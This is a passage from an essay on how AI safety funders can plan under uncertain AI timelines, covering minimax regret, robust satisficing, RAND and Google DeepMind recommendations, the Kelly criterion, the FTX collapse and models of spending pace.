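The funder's choice of Sprint therefore depends on the difference between 50 per cent and 47, and nobody knows the chance of arrival in 2028 that precisely. Erdil gives a 20 per cent chance that AI will surpass any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives 50 per cent or more. If these are used as rough values of *p*, Erdil's forecast favours Build and Kokotajlo's favours Sprint. Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 35 to 65 per cent for the automation of all white-collar work before 2028, and the two ends of that range also favour different plans.

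Mixed also loses less expected value when the funder has the probability wrong. If the evidence really supports 20 per cent, Sprint's expected value is 3.6 units below Build's, while Mixed's is 1.0 below. At 65 per cent, Mixed is 1.7 units below Sprint, and Build is 4.6 below. But a funder with strong grounds for 80 per cent would give up 3.1 of Sprint's 9.8 units by choosing Mixed, which is a lot to give up for protection against a one-in-five chance.

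The result of satisficing depends on what counts as good enough. If the funder needs 5 units, Mixed succeeds at all three dates, Build at two and Sprint at one. If it needs 8, Build still succeeds at two and Sprint at one, but Mixed fails at all three. For a group that fears ruin, a natural threshold is having enough money, staff and credibility left to carry on after a wrong forecast.

After ranking the three plans, the funder can still try to repair them. Sprint fails at the later dates because it leaves nothing behind. Suppose the funder holds back a fifth of Sprint's budget and stops its grantees from staking their reputations on 2028, which changes the payoffs to 10, 4 and 4. The expected value rises to 7.0, higher than any of the original plans, and the largest regret falls to 5, the same as for Mixed. Real repairs won't always work this well. This one does because the last fifth of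 Sprint's budget was buying only 2 units of payoff at the early date.

### Where the method can mislead

The minimax regret rule can select a different plan depending on which scenarios the funder lists. Suppose the funder adds a scenario in which AI arrives in 2028 and an unusually receptive legislature lets Sprint achieve 20 units, Mixed 8 and Build 1. The largest regret for Mixed rises to 12, while Sprint's is still 9, so the rule now selects Sprint. This would happen even if the chance of such a legislature were one in a thousand, because the rule doesn't use probabilities.

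RAND's analysts limit the problem by including only plausible futures, meaning ones that no available information refutes, but they still give full weight to every scenario they include. Counting the scenarios in which a plan succeeds has a related weakness. With a bar of 8 units, Build succeeds at two of the funder's three dates. If the list had contained two early dates and one late one, Sprint would have succeeded at two of the three. Whoever draws up the list in effect gives each date equal weight, which is hard to distinguish from giving each an equal probability.

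Mogensen and Thorstad examine this objection in detail. Analysts can judge a plan over a range of probability distributions instead of a range of futures, but to say that the plan does well on most of them, they need a way to measure "most". If that measure is itself a probability, it averages the distributions into a single one, which the method was meant to avoid. One reply is that the measure isn't a probability, because the right response to poor evidence is an imprecise belief, so no distribution in the range is the correct one. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this will persuade. They also note that the reply doesn't help analysts who count futures, because exactly one of those futures will happen.

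Adding a plan that the funder would reject can also change which plan the minimax regret rule chooses. Suppose a consultant proposes a fourth plan, Crash, which would do 18 units of good if AI arrives in 2028 but would alienate so many allies that it did 6 units of harm at either later date. Crash has an expected value of 6.0, lower than Sprint or Mixed, and a largest regret of 15, so neither rule would choose it. But regret for 2028 is now measured against Crash's 18 units. This raises the largest regret for Mixed from 5 to 11 while Sprint's stays at 9, so the minimax regret rule switches from Mixed to Sprint.

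Mogensen and Thorstad think this is a good reason not to define "good enough" by regret, as RAND's analysts usually do. They prefer a fixed threshold, which doesn't move when someone proposes another plan. A fixed threshold also suits catastrophes better, since a disaster is just as bad if nothing could have prevented it. RAND argues for regret because decision-makers want to avoid choices that will look foolish in hindsight. Grantmakers who answer to a board may well feel the same, but protecting their own position doesn't make their grants any better.

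The two philosophers defend satisficing with an analogy to voting, in which each probability distribution is a voter. In plurality voting, each voter backs only the plan with the highest expected value, while in approval voting each backs every plan that is good enough. Suppose that in the funder's example every value of *p* from 0 to 100 per cent has an equal vote. Sprint wins the plurality vote with 53 per cent, against 32 for Build and 15 for Mixed. If a plan needs an expected value of at least 5 units to be good enough, Mixed wins the approval vote with 100 per cent, against 65 for Sprint and 46 for Build.

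Under plurality voting, a plan can lose just because someone splits it into similar versions. If 60 per cent of voters prefer a combined climate policy to a tax, the combined policy wins. But if it is split into two versions with slightly different subsidies, each may get 30 per cent and the tax wins with 40. Plans are easy to subdivide in this way, so plurality voting would give arbitrary results. Approval voting with a fixed threshold avoids the problem. Mogensen and Thorstad concede that other voting rules might do better still without any threshold, and they conclude only that robust satisficing deserves more study. The method is also too new to have a record of success over the long periods for which RAND designed it.

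A mix can also fail because each part is too small. Half a lobbying team may be unable to follow a bill through committee, and half the money for a new institute may pay for an office and a director but no researchers. If splitting the budget left both halves too small to work, Mixed might score 2, 3 and 3. Its expected value would be 2.5 and its largest regret 10, so it would lose to Sprint on both measures.

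A large funder can avoid this by paying some organisations to sprint and others to build, each at full size. A small organisation usually can't, and may do better to choose one kind of work and leave the hedging to the rest of the field. It then needs to know what others are doing, because if twenty small groups independently conclude that Sprint has a slightly higher expected value, they will all choose it and the field will have no mix.

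### Whether expected value already favours a mix

Mogensen and Thorstad quote the philosopher John Broome, whose advice on climate policy is to keep using expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values". They worry that a plan that is best on someone's best guess may be disastrous on other probabilities that the evidence allows. Broome's advice is easier to defend if the best guess reflects the uncertainty. A funder that spreads its probabilities over several decades, as Ord does, has already accounted for much of what could go wrong with a bet on arrival in 2028.

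Whether expected value then recommends a mix depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose the good a funder does grows with the square root of what it spends, so that four times the money does twice the good. It spends a share *s* on work that is useful only if AI arrives early and the rest on work that is useful only if AI arrives late. If *p* is the chance of early arrival and the two kinds of work are otherwise equally effective, the expected value is *p*√*s* + (1 − *p*)√(1 − *s*). This is highest when the last pound spent on each does the same expected good, which happens when

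*s*/(1 − *s*) = (*p*/(1 − *p*))².

At a 50 per cent chance of early arrival, the funder should split its money evenly. At 60 per cent, it should put 69 per cent into early work. A mistake in the forecast loses very little value. If the right probability is 60 per cent, a funder that splits evenly loses about 2 per cent of the value it could have had, while one that puts everything into early work loses 17 per cent. If returns didn't diminish, the funder would maximise expected value by putting everything into early work as soon as the chance of early arrival passed 50 per cent.

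The three-plan example makes the same assumption. If returns were proportional to spending, splitting the budget equally between Sprint and Build would score 6.5, 5 and 4.5, the averages of their scores, and no set of probabilities could make the split better than both. Mixed scores 7, 6 and 5 because the first half of each budget does more good than the second. Returns probably do diminish for most funders, since they pay for the best applications first, but they rise for a project that hasn't yet reached its working size. A funder should therefore find out whether each grantee's returns are rising or diminishing before it spends more time estimating the probability of a 2028 arrival.

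*General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*, a philosophy paper on planning methods for deep uncertainty, offers a way to accept expected value and still use RAND's method. The paper distinguishes the standard that makes an act right from the procedure someone should use to decide. For example, a parent who acts directly out of love may do more good than one who calculates the expected value of each act. Similarly, an institution might achieve higher expected value by testing and repairing its plans than by trying to calculate the expected value of each.

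That seems the most sensible way to combine the two for AI safety. An expected-value calculation ranks only the plans that someone has thought of, and it can easily leave out how a failed plan affects later opportunities. Searching for failures reveals such omissions. The post *How to think about an uncertain future* similarly argues that effective altruists rely on expected-value calculations for long-term questions to which they are often poorly suited. But once a funder has repaired its plans, it has no reason to ignore good evidence about the probabilities. If expected value and minimax regret then disagree by a few per cent, as they do in the example, the difference is smaller than the error in the inputs, and the funder can reasonably take the safer plan.

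### What RAND and Google DeepMind recommend

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, April 2026) applies similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined there as systems able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The researchers advise planners to use forecasts to construct scenarios, and not to optimise for a single date. They had language models draft most of the text under their direction.

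Sarma and colleagues reject the argument that it is always safer to prepare for early arrival. If AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the harm could be severe and easy to see, while the harm from preparing too much is harder to see because nobody can count the research that a premature regulation prevented. Taken to extremes, the argument that preparing too little does more harm could justify almost any amount of precaution. They therefore separate investments that are useful whenever AI arrives, such as the expertise to evaluate AI systems, from those that make sense only on particular timelines, such as strict safety requirements in the near term. They would fund the first group whatever the forecast, and would state the assumptions behind the second and reassess them as evidence comes in.

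Their advice to research funders is to pay for work that reduces the uncertainties that matter most to decisions. They propose:

- independent attempts to replicate and break the most influential forecasting models, which small teams have built with little outside review;
- frequent forecasting tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, to find out whose predictions deserve weight;
- lasting support for independent evaluators, instead of one-off grants, so that they can replace tests as fast as companies' models outgrow them;
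- better models of how AI spreads through the economy;
- regular measurement of how much AI contributes to AI research.

Sarma and colleagues argue that planners who mean to adapt need to know what to watch, and that better measurement reduces the risk of surprise even if nobody can predict the year. This is their answer to why RAND would produce such a list, which may seem odd because Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, argues that seeking predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous on problems such as climate change. METR's assessment of Anthropic supports Sarma and colleagues, since it led the AI Futures Project to move its forecasts within days.

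The list has weaknesses as a guide for AI safety funders. RAND is one of the evaluators that Sarma and colleagues say need more money. They also concede that on the shortest timelines most of this work would not matter, because AI would arrive before the work was ready. They defend it anyway, arguing that building unnecessary forecasting infrastructure would be a far smaller mistake than neglecting it, but they had warned against taking this kind of argument too far. Some forecasters now expect automated research in 2027, so a funder should begin with measurements that can produce results in months and be slower to pay for new institutions.

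An investment that holds up across arrival dates can still depend on contested values. Sarma and colleagues want the US government to keep supporting domestic AI research and computing infrastructure, whatever the timeline, to maintain its competitive advantage. A funder who thinks competition between developers makes takeover more likely would consider that support harmful at every date. Lempert, Popper and Bankes asked analysts to test plans against different parties' values as well as different futures, and safety funders should do the same before they adopt someone else's list of robust investments.

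Google DeepMind faces a narrower version of the problem, since it has to choose safety techniques without knowing when it will need them. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, assume that timelines are very uncertain but that AI matching the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks could plausibly exist by 2030. They conclude that a developer needs an "anytime" approach that it could put in place quickly whenever necessary.

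They favour techniques that fit into how companies already train and run models. A developer can monitor a model's outputs for signs of harmful behaviour, restrict what the model has access to, and use AI to help people judge work they couldn't check alone. These techniques are rougher than the general theoretical guarantees that some researchers hope for, but they will be ready sooner. Unlike Sprint, this approach doesn't depend on AI arriving by 2030, because a developer that has built a good monitoring system can still use and improve it in 2032.

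Shah and colleagues also say when their approach would fail. It assumes that developers will keep building AI by scaling up computing power and data, mainly using learning and search. If progress on that path stalls, much of the research loses its relevance, but the danger also becomes less pressing, so they call this a relatively graceful failure. If developers switch to a different kind of AI, many of the plans will no longer fit and DeepMind will have to fundamentally rethink its approach. The later AI arrives, the more time there is for such a switch to happen.

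The paper leaves out foundational research that might take many years, though Shah and colleagues think it could bring greater safety benefits. Leaving that research to others is reasonable for a company that may have to protect a powerful system at short notice. But a funder who finances only anytime techniques is exposed to a change in how developers build AI, and some of the foundational work that could protect against it has to start long before anyone knows whether the change will happen.

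## How much to stake on one bet

A good mix of plans can still fail if one of them puts too much at risk. The policy group that prepared for 2027 might have survived its mistake if it had staked a fifth of its reserve instead of all of it. Gamblers and investors can size repeated bets with the Kelly criterion, a rule that maximises the long-run growth of their money. AI safety work meets only some of the rule's assumptions, so it helps to understand where the rule comes from before applying it.

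### Deriving the Kelly criterion

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games before anyone else has them. With a perfect wire, the gambler would bet everything on every game. If the wire is sometimes wrong, betting everything every time still gives the highest average wealth, but the gambler is certain to go broke eventually. Kelly instead looked for the fraction of their money the gambler should stake on every game to make it grow fastest.

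Suppose a bet wins with probability *p* and pays a profit of *b* for each unit staked, while a loss costs the whole stake. A gambler who stakes a fraction *f* multiplies their money by 1 + *bf* after a win and by 1 − *f* after a loss. Over many bets, the share of wins will be close to *p*. Logarithms turn the repeated multiplication into addition, so the growth rate per round is

*g*(*f*) = *p* ln(1 + *bf*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*).

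A larger stake increases both the gain from a win and the damage from a loss. Growth is fastest where the two effects balance, which is where the slope of this function, *pb*/(1 + *bf*) − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*), equals zero. Solving for *f* gives

*f* = *p* − (1 − *p*)/*b*.

If the answer is zero or less, the gambler shouldn't bet.

In a double-or-nothing bet with a 60 per cent chance of winning, *p* is 0.6 and *b* is 1, so the Kelly stake is 20 per cent of the gambler's money. A gambler who stakes everything every round multiplies their money by 1.2 a round on average, or 6.2 times after ten rounds. That average comes entirely from the 0.6 per cent chance of winning all ten rounds and ending with 1,024 times the starting sum, and in every other case the gambler ends with nothing.

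Over 100 rounds, the gap between the average and the typical result becomes very large. Half of all gamblers with a given stake would do at least as well as the median shown below.

| Stake | Typical growth per round | Median after 100 rounds | Average after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +1.5% | 4.5 times the start | 7.2 times |
| 20% (Kelly) | +2.0% | 7.5 times | 50 times |
| 40% | −0.2% | 0.8 times | 2,200 times |
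| 100% | Ruin | Nothing | 83 million times |

More than half of the gamblers who stake 40 per cent lose money, although their average is over 40 times that of the gamblers who stake 20 per cent.

The Kelly formula allows only small stakes on long shots. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, gives an example from lotteries. Someone who picks unpopular numbers could have an expected profit of 82.7 per cent, but the Kelly stake is only $65 for every $10 million they own. The stake is so small because most of the expected profit comes from prizes they will almost certainly never win.

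The fraction *f* never exceeds *p*, however large the prize. The policy group gave its campaign a 40 per cent chance of success, so under this rule no prize could have justified staking more than 40 per cent of its reserve. If success would have brought in three times the stake, the formula gives 0.4 − 0.6/3, or 20 per cent. If it would have brought in less than one and a half times the stake, the group should have staked nothing under the formula.

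### Allowing for wrong odds

A gambler who overestimates the chance of winning will stake too much. If the chance in the double-or-nothing game is really 55 per cent, the right stake is 10 per cent of the gambler's money, which then grows by 0.5 per cent a round. Someone who believes the chance is 60 per cent stakes 20 per cent and makes no progress, even though the bet is in their favour. If the chance is really 50 per cent, someone staking 20 per cent typically loses 2 per cent of their money a round.

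*Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) gives a formula for even-odds bets with a small edge. If the chance of winning is 0.5 + *δ*, and a gambler stakes a fraction *a* of their money on each bet, their money grows at a rate of about 2*aδ* − *a*²/2. Growth is fastest when *a* is 2*δ*. A gambler who follows this rule but thinks their edge is twice its true size will stake 4*δ*, and their money will not grow. If they overestimate their edge by more than that, they will lose money over time.

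By the same formula, staking either half or one and a half times the right amount reduces growth by a quarter. In the 60 per cent game, stakes of 10 and 30 per cent each produce growth of about 1.5 per cent a round, but the larger stake produces swings three times as large. Staking too much is more dangerous than staking too little, because it can lose nearly all the money rather than just reduce growth to nothing.

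Practitioners therefore often use fractional Kelly, staking a fixed fraction, such as half, of what the formula gives. Edward Thorp, the mathematician who applied the criterion to blackjack, was mainly concerned that people tend to overestimate their chances, as Downey reports in *Why fractional Kelly*. In Thorp's example, half Kelly guards against this and gives up at most about a quarter of the growth. Metel (2017), in *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates*, tried several ways of allowing for errors in the estimates, and the method with the highest returns staked much less than standard Kelly.

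Taking other people's estimates seriously is another reason to stake less. *Never Go Full Kelly* points out that whoever is on the other side of a bet may know something the gambler doesn't. Suppose the gambler puts the chance of winning at 60 per cent, the market price implies 50, and each estimate reflects half of the relevant information. The gambler should then use 55 per cent, which cuts the stake from 20 per cent of the bankroll to 10.

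Even a gambler who has the odds right can do badly. Ziemba describes a simulation in which 1,000 gamblers each started with $1,000 and made 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14 per cent. With full Kelly, the median gambler finished with $17,269 and 166 had more than $100,000, but 130 failed to finish ahead and the unluckiest had $18 left. With half Kelly, the median fell to $8,043 and only one gambler had more than $100,000. However, the number who failed to finish ahead fell to 46, and the unluckiest had $145 left.

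Some professionals stake far less than half the Kelly amount. The investor Mohnish Pabrai considered a company whose shares he gave an 80 per cent chance of at least doubling within two years, a 19 per cent chance of breaking even and a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. The Kelly stake was 97.5 per cent of his wealth, but he invested 10 per cent. Ziemba thinks a stake well below Kelly was appropriate, since Pabrai had other opportunities and might have misjudged the probabilities. However, staking a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount, known as fractional Kelly, doesn't fully protect against misjudged odds. *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (2025) treats fractional Kelly as a remedy for short-term swings and calls the losses from bad estimates an open issue.

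### The dispute over what the criterion proves

The physicist Ole Peters thinks that people who maximise expected value are often using the wrong kind of average. In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (Peters, 2011), he traces expected value to 1654, when Pascal and Fermat worked out how players should divide the pot if they had to abandon a game of dice. They listed every way the game could have ended and averaged the winnings. That may be a fair way to divide a pot, but someone deciding whether to play will get only one of those outcomes. Peters accepts the average when many people make independent bets and share the proceeds, or when it matches what happens to one person over time.

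*Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) illustrates the difference with a coin that adds 50 per cent to a player's wealth on heads and removes 40 per cent on tails. Average wealth rises by 5 per cent a toss. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5 per cent a toss. Peters and Gell-Mann propose that a rational person should maximise growth over time. This means maximising expected value when gains and losses are fixed sums that don't depend on wealth, and following the Kelly criterion when they are proportional to wealth.

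The economist Paul Samuelson spent decades arguing against the criterion. In *The backward art of investing money*, he argues that only people with logarithmic utility should maximise long-run growth. Utility measures how much someone values each outcome, and it is logarithmic in money if every doubling of their wealth is worth the same to them.

In letters to Ziemba, Samuelson described three investors who can buy an asset that turns each dollar into either $4 or 25 cents, with equal probability. Tom's utility is the square root of his wealth, and he invests all of it. Dick has logarithmic utility and invests half. Harriet, whose utility is −1 divided by her wealth, fears losses more and invests two-ninths. Their choices still differ when the investment is repeated. After enough rounds Dick will almost certainly be richer than either of the others, but Tom still has the highest average wealth,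 and Harriet's expected utility would be lower if she copied Dick.

Abram Demski makes a similar case in the forum post *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*. If someone values every dollar equally and their bets are independent, they maximise their average final wealth by maximising the average payoff of each bet, so repetition alone gives them no reason to stake less. Most people think it would be mad to stake everything again and again. Demski concludes that they don't value every dollar equally, and that logarithmic utility is closer to what they want.

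Demski also doubts that planning for the typical result is a good principle. Suppose a player with $100 stakes half their money on each of 100 fair coin tosses, and a win pays twice the stake in profit. With 50 wins they finish with the $100 they started with. With 51 they have $400, and with 49 they have $25. Those last two results average $212.50, so ignoring small departures from 50 wins leaves out a lot of value. Maximising the median would also mean ignoring how bad the worst 49 per cent of results were.

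*The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner, 2025) generalises Paul Samuelson's critique by showing that, over a long horizon, someone who maximises expected utility usually chooses on the basis of extremely unlikely events. In the 60 per cent game, for example, gamblers who stake 40 per cent get most of their average after 100 rounds from sequences with around 78 wins, and the chance of winning that often is roughly 1 in 9,000. A very cautious investor also chooses on the basis of unlikely events, giving up large gains to avoid an equally improbable disaster. Eden and colleagues don't say whether such choices are mistaken.

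Peters's approach, known as ergodicity economics, is still disputed. Matthew Ford and John Kay, in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, call it traditional growth maximisation with a new justification. Eleven researchers, including Peters, replied that Ford and Kay had misunderstood the theory. In *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics*, Ford and Kay maintain that their criticism remains unanswered. One experiment, *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, found that people became more cautious when their gains and losses were proportional to their wealth, as Peters's theory predicts. Because the experiment tested how people behave, it can't settle how a charity ought to act.

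Both sides agree that, over a long enough run, a Kelly bettor will almost certainly overtake anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction, although someone who stakes everything ends with more money on average. They also agree that a Kelly bettor can lose nearly everything in any finite run. Ziemba, who defends the Kelly criterion and has taught it to hedge fund managers, concedes that Samuelson's objections are correct in theory. Kelly had already written that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler weighs being broke against having a fortune.

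How much an altruist should stake depends on how much good the next pound would do. A small donor can treat returns as nearly constant, because the donation is tiny compared with the cause's total funding. A large funder's returns diminish, but they may not diminish as fast as logarithmic returns. In the 60 per cent game, someone with constant returns should stake everything, and someone with logarithmic returns should stake 20 per cent, which is the Kelly stake. With Harriet's utility the stake is 10 per cent, the same as half Kelly. If the good a funder does grows with the square root of its spending, as in the earlier example of splitting a budget, it should stake 38 per cent, though its money would then typically grow by only 0.1 per cent a round. Diminishing returns are therefore a reason not to stake everything, but they don't by themselves justify the Kelly stake.

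### Sam Bankman-Fried and the collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and said he meant to give his fortune away. The FTX Future Fund, which distributed some of it, supported many small, new organisations, including AI safety groups. Constantin's *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad* collects what Bankman-Fried said about risk before the exchange failed.

In an April 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bankman-Fried agreed that altruists should be far more willing to gamble than people who invest for themselves. A second million does little for one person's happiness, but he thought the world's problems could absorb at least $100 billion before good uses ran out. In 2020 he had discussed a one-off bet with a 10 per cent chance of paying 10,000 times the stake. For someone with $100,000, the Kelly stake is about $10,000. He said he would probably risk $50,000,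 because his own utility was closer to linear. The odds are so generous that someone who bet half their money every time would typically still grow richer, though much more slowly than with the Kelly stake.

He went much further in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen asked whether he would play, and keep playing, a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried accepted, provided the new Earths were in separate universes, and suggested that repeated play might lead to "an enormously valuable existence". After ten rounds the average outcome is 1.22 Earths, but nothing is left in 839 cases out of 840.

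Constantin's main objection is that a donor's returns do diminish. The first grants go to the best projects and later ones to weaker projects, so $2 billion does less than twice as much good as $1 billion. The Future Fund spread its own grants over many small groups, which fits that pattern better than it fits a single cause that could absorb unlimited money. Constantin also notes that Bankman-Fried cited founding FTX as an example of bold risk-taking, because he had given it only a 20 per cent chance of success. But many cautious people would start a company at those odds, because they could gain far more than they would lose and would not have to stake everything they have.

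In the 60 per cent game, a typical bettor's money still grows at any stake up to about 39 per cent, so Constantin goes too far in claiming that betting above Kelly means accepting almost certain ruin. Repeated all-or-nothing bets, which Bankman-Fried defended, do make ruin almost certain.

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 after fraudulently using customers' money for trading and losing billions of dollars. The Future Fund's staff resigned that month and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. Groups that had hired people because of those promises had to find other funders or cut back, and some charities later returned money they had received. The collapse also harmed people who had taken nothing from FTX. As Constantin describes, critics asked whether effective altruism or utilitarianism leads to fraud, and Vipul Naik argued that the movement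 had been too keen to encourage young people to take risks.

Bet size and fraud explain different parts of this harm. Constantin considers it undeniable that Bankman-Fried's beliefs about risk led him to take reckless risks. For example, FTX had borrowed against a token it issued itself, so a fall in the token's price could bring down the company. That helps explain how a fortune disappeared within days. But someone can bet too much without touching anyone else's money, and FTX's customers bore the loss because of the fraud. Fraud probably also accounts for most of the damage to the movement's reputation, since people rarely blame a philosophy when a donor's business fails honestly.

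The grantees would have lost their funding in either case. A group that relied on the Future Fund for all its income had in effect staked everything on one company, whether or not it thought of the grant as a bet. It could have reduced that risk by finding a second funder or hiring more slowly than the promised money allowed.

### Which assumptions hold for AI safety

Kelly's theory requires that the gambler can reinvest profits and vary the size of the stake. Kelly illustrated the first requirement with a gambler whose wife allows him to bet one dollar a week but not to reinvest his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected value every week, because a loss doesn't reduce what he can bet the next week. A programme manager is in much the same position if their budget lapses each year and returns at the same level whatever happens.

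Most safety funders can save money for later, but they don't get a grant back when it succeeds, even if it makes catastrophe less likely. The criterion is therefore little help with grants, where the main question is how fast to spend. It is more useful for a foundation's investments, including any shares in AI companies, and for resources that success can renew, such as credibility and political access. An official who acts on good advice may gain influence and listen more closely next time, so a group that keeps some of its access after a failure can rebuild it.

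The odds of a bet on AI are much harder to know than the odds in blackjack. Suppose a group can make a bet that returns a profit of twice its stake if AI surpasses human experts before 2029, and loses the stake otherwise. With Kokotajlo's forecast of about 50 per cent, the Kelly stake is 25 per cent of the group's money. With Erdil's 20 per cent, the group shouldn't bet at all. Averaging the two forecasts gives a probability of 35 per cent and a stake of 2.5 per cent. Half Kelly on Kokotajlo's forecast would still be 12.5 per cent, five times as much. A group that disagrees with other well-informed forecasters should therefore move its probability towards theirs first, and then reduce its stake to allow for error.

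Stakes also can't always be divided into small amounts. Ziemba points out that a Kelly bettor who doesn't borrow can never go bankrupt, because they never stake everything. If money comes only in whole units, at worst they are left with one unit and have to stop betting. A charity has to stop much sooner, once it can no longer pay its core staff, even though it still has money in the bank. Suppose it has £2 million and needs £1.5 million to keep operating. If it stakes 20 per cent of everything and loses twice, it has £1.28 million left, which is too little to continue. If it stakes 20 per cent of only the £500,000 above its minimum, it risks £100,000 the first time and a little less after each loss, and these bets alone can never force it to close. People have even less room to divide their stakes, since a student can't leave only part of a doctorate.

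Projects that depend on the same arrival date count as one bet. An organisation that puts 20 per cent of its resources into each of three projects, all of which need AI to arrive in 2027, has staked 60 per cent. In the double-or-nothing game, a player who stakes 60 per cent of their money each round typically loses 8 per cent of it per round, even with a 60 per cent chance of winning.

Groups that share a cause can reasonably take larger individual stakes, provided their bets are independent. Suppose ten groups hold equal shares of a cause's money and each stakes everything on a different 60 per cent bet. The chance that all ten lose is about 1 in 9,500. If they all bet on the same arrival date, it is 40 per cent. An altruist has no reason to mind which groups survive as long as the cause has enough left to continue, so the relevant stake is the share of the cause's resources at risk. A donor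 who provides 1 per cent of a cause's money can stake that whole contribution on one project while putting only 1 per cent of the cause's money at risk. But if forty such donors back the same project, 40 per cent is at risk, and the cause's money would typically shrink.

This works only if the surviving groups can use the resources the cause still has. Peters requires an agreement to share the proceeds, and safety groups that compete for donors and staff rarely have one. A large funder can partly make up for this by supporting whichever approaches succeed and helping good people move out of groups that close. It can't protect the survivors from every loss, because some resources belong to the whole field. A group that stakes the credibility of AI safety researchers on one prediction about what will happen by a certain date also risks the standing of other groups, which haven't agreed to the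 bet.

### When a large stake is right

The argument for holding something back assumes there will be a later chance to use it. Peters and Gell-Mann say their methods aren't meant for a coin toss after which the player drops dead. The last opportunity to prevent an AI takeover would be close to that case, because money left over would be worthless. A group that knew it faced such an opportunity should spend whatever would improve the odds, even if success were unlikely.

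A large stake can also be right when a smaller one would achieve nothing. *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* gives the example of someone who has $2.50, needs $5 for the bus home, and cares about nothing else at that moment. A fair double-or-nothing bet gives them a 50 per cent chance of getting home, so they should stake all they have. A lobbying team faces a similar threshold if it is too small to follow a bill through committee.

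Suppose a group can spend its reserve on a campaign now or save it for an opportunity that may come later. The campaign would do 10 units of good if it succeeded, and its chance of success is 30 per cent if the group spends the whole reserve but only 5 per cent if it spends half. If the later opportunity comes, the full reserve would do 6 units of good and half of it would do 4. Let *r* be the chance that it comes. On average, spending everything now does 3 units of good, spending half now does 0.5 + 4*r*, and waiting does 6*r*. The group should therefore spend everything now if *r* is below 50 per cent and wait if *r* is above it. Spending half is never the best choice, because it gives the campaign so little chance of success.

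These figures are invented, but the forecasts of late 2026 fall on both sides of the threshold. If the automation of all white-collar work ended every later opportunity, Lifland and colleagues' range for the chance of that happening before 2028 would put *r* between 35 and 65 per cent. If Greenblatt is right that most of the important decisions come after 2028, a second opportunity is considerably more likely, and the group should usually wait. So before it commits its whole reserve, the group needs evidence that the opportunity is the last, as well as evidence that AI will arrive soon. People who are certain of a date can easily confuse these two kinds of evidence.

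The opposite mistake is to keep making small bets out of habit. A group that stakes a tenth of its remaining reserve each year and loses every time still has 59 per cent of the original after five years. That money helps if the sixth year brings a better opportunity, but if transformative AI arrives first and people lose control of it, more than half of the reserve will have gone unused.

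## How fast a funder should spend

A foundation that keeps every bet small can still give its money away too quickly, or still have most of it when transformative AI arrives. Donors have long had to choose between giving now and investing to give more later, and not knowing when transformative AI will arrive makes the choice harder.

### The case for patience

£1 million invested at 5 per cent a year after inflation becomes £1.6 million in ten years and £11.5 million in fifty. A donor who cares about people fifty years from now as much as people today, and who expects to find equally good uses for the money then, can do far more by waiting. Supporters call this patient philanthropy.

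*Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) models several funders who support the same cause but differ in how much they value future benefits. In the simplest cases, the patient funders spend nothing early on and the impatient ones spend nothing later. A patient funder thinks the others are spending too much too soon, so its best response is to save for the years when their money has gone. In some circumstances it would invest for centuries.

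An AI safety funder may not have centuries. Even *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* concedes that there is no simple model of how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time. Suppose money becomes useless once transformative AI arrives, and the chance of arrival is *h* each year. If the fund earns a return of *r*, holding a pound for a year does more expected good than spending it today only if

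(1 + *r*)(1 − *h*) > 1.

If a fund earns 5 per cent a year, waiting to spend is worthwhile only if the chance of arrival is below 4.8 per cent a year. Ord's median arrival date of 2038 is twelve years away, which implies a chance of about 5.6 per cent a year if that chance stays constant, so waiting would lose a little. Lifland and colleagues gave at least a 35 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. If such AI made money useless, a fund would have to grow by at least 54 per cent in the next 13 months to justify waiting.

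This test assumes that each pound does the same good however much the funder spends that year. In practice, a funder makes its best grants first, so each extra pound it spends that year does less good. A funder that fails the test should therefore spend faster, but not spend everything at once. It needs a fuller model to find the right pace.

### How money becomes a chance of success

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, imagined a single funder who controls all the money meant for reducing AI risk, which they put at about $4 billion. The funder wants the best possible chance that AI goes well. Their model has five steps:

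1. The fund *M* grows at a rate *r* and shrinks as the funder pays for research (*x*<sub>R</sub>) and influence (*x*<sub>I</sub>), so its yearly change is *rM* − *x*<sub>R</sub> − *x*<sub>I</sub>.
2. Spending builds up two stocks. Research, *R*, includes technical knowledge and skilled people. Influence, *I*, is control over how companies develop AI, through personal contacts or laws, for example. Doubling a year's spending adds only 1.23 times as much research, or 1.15 times as much influence. Research loses about 3 per cent of its value a year, while influence loses half in under three years and becomes more expensive as others compete for it.
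3. The two stocks combine into preparedness, *S* = (*γR*<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − *γ*)*I*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>. Here *γ* is the relative importance of research, and *ρ* measures how easily research can replace influence.
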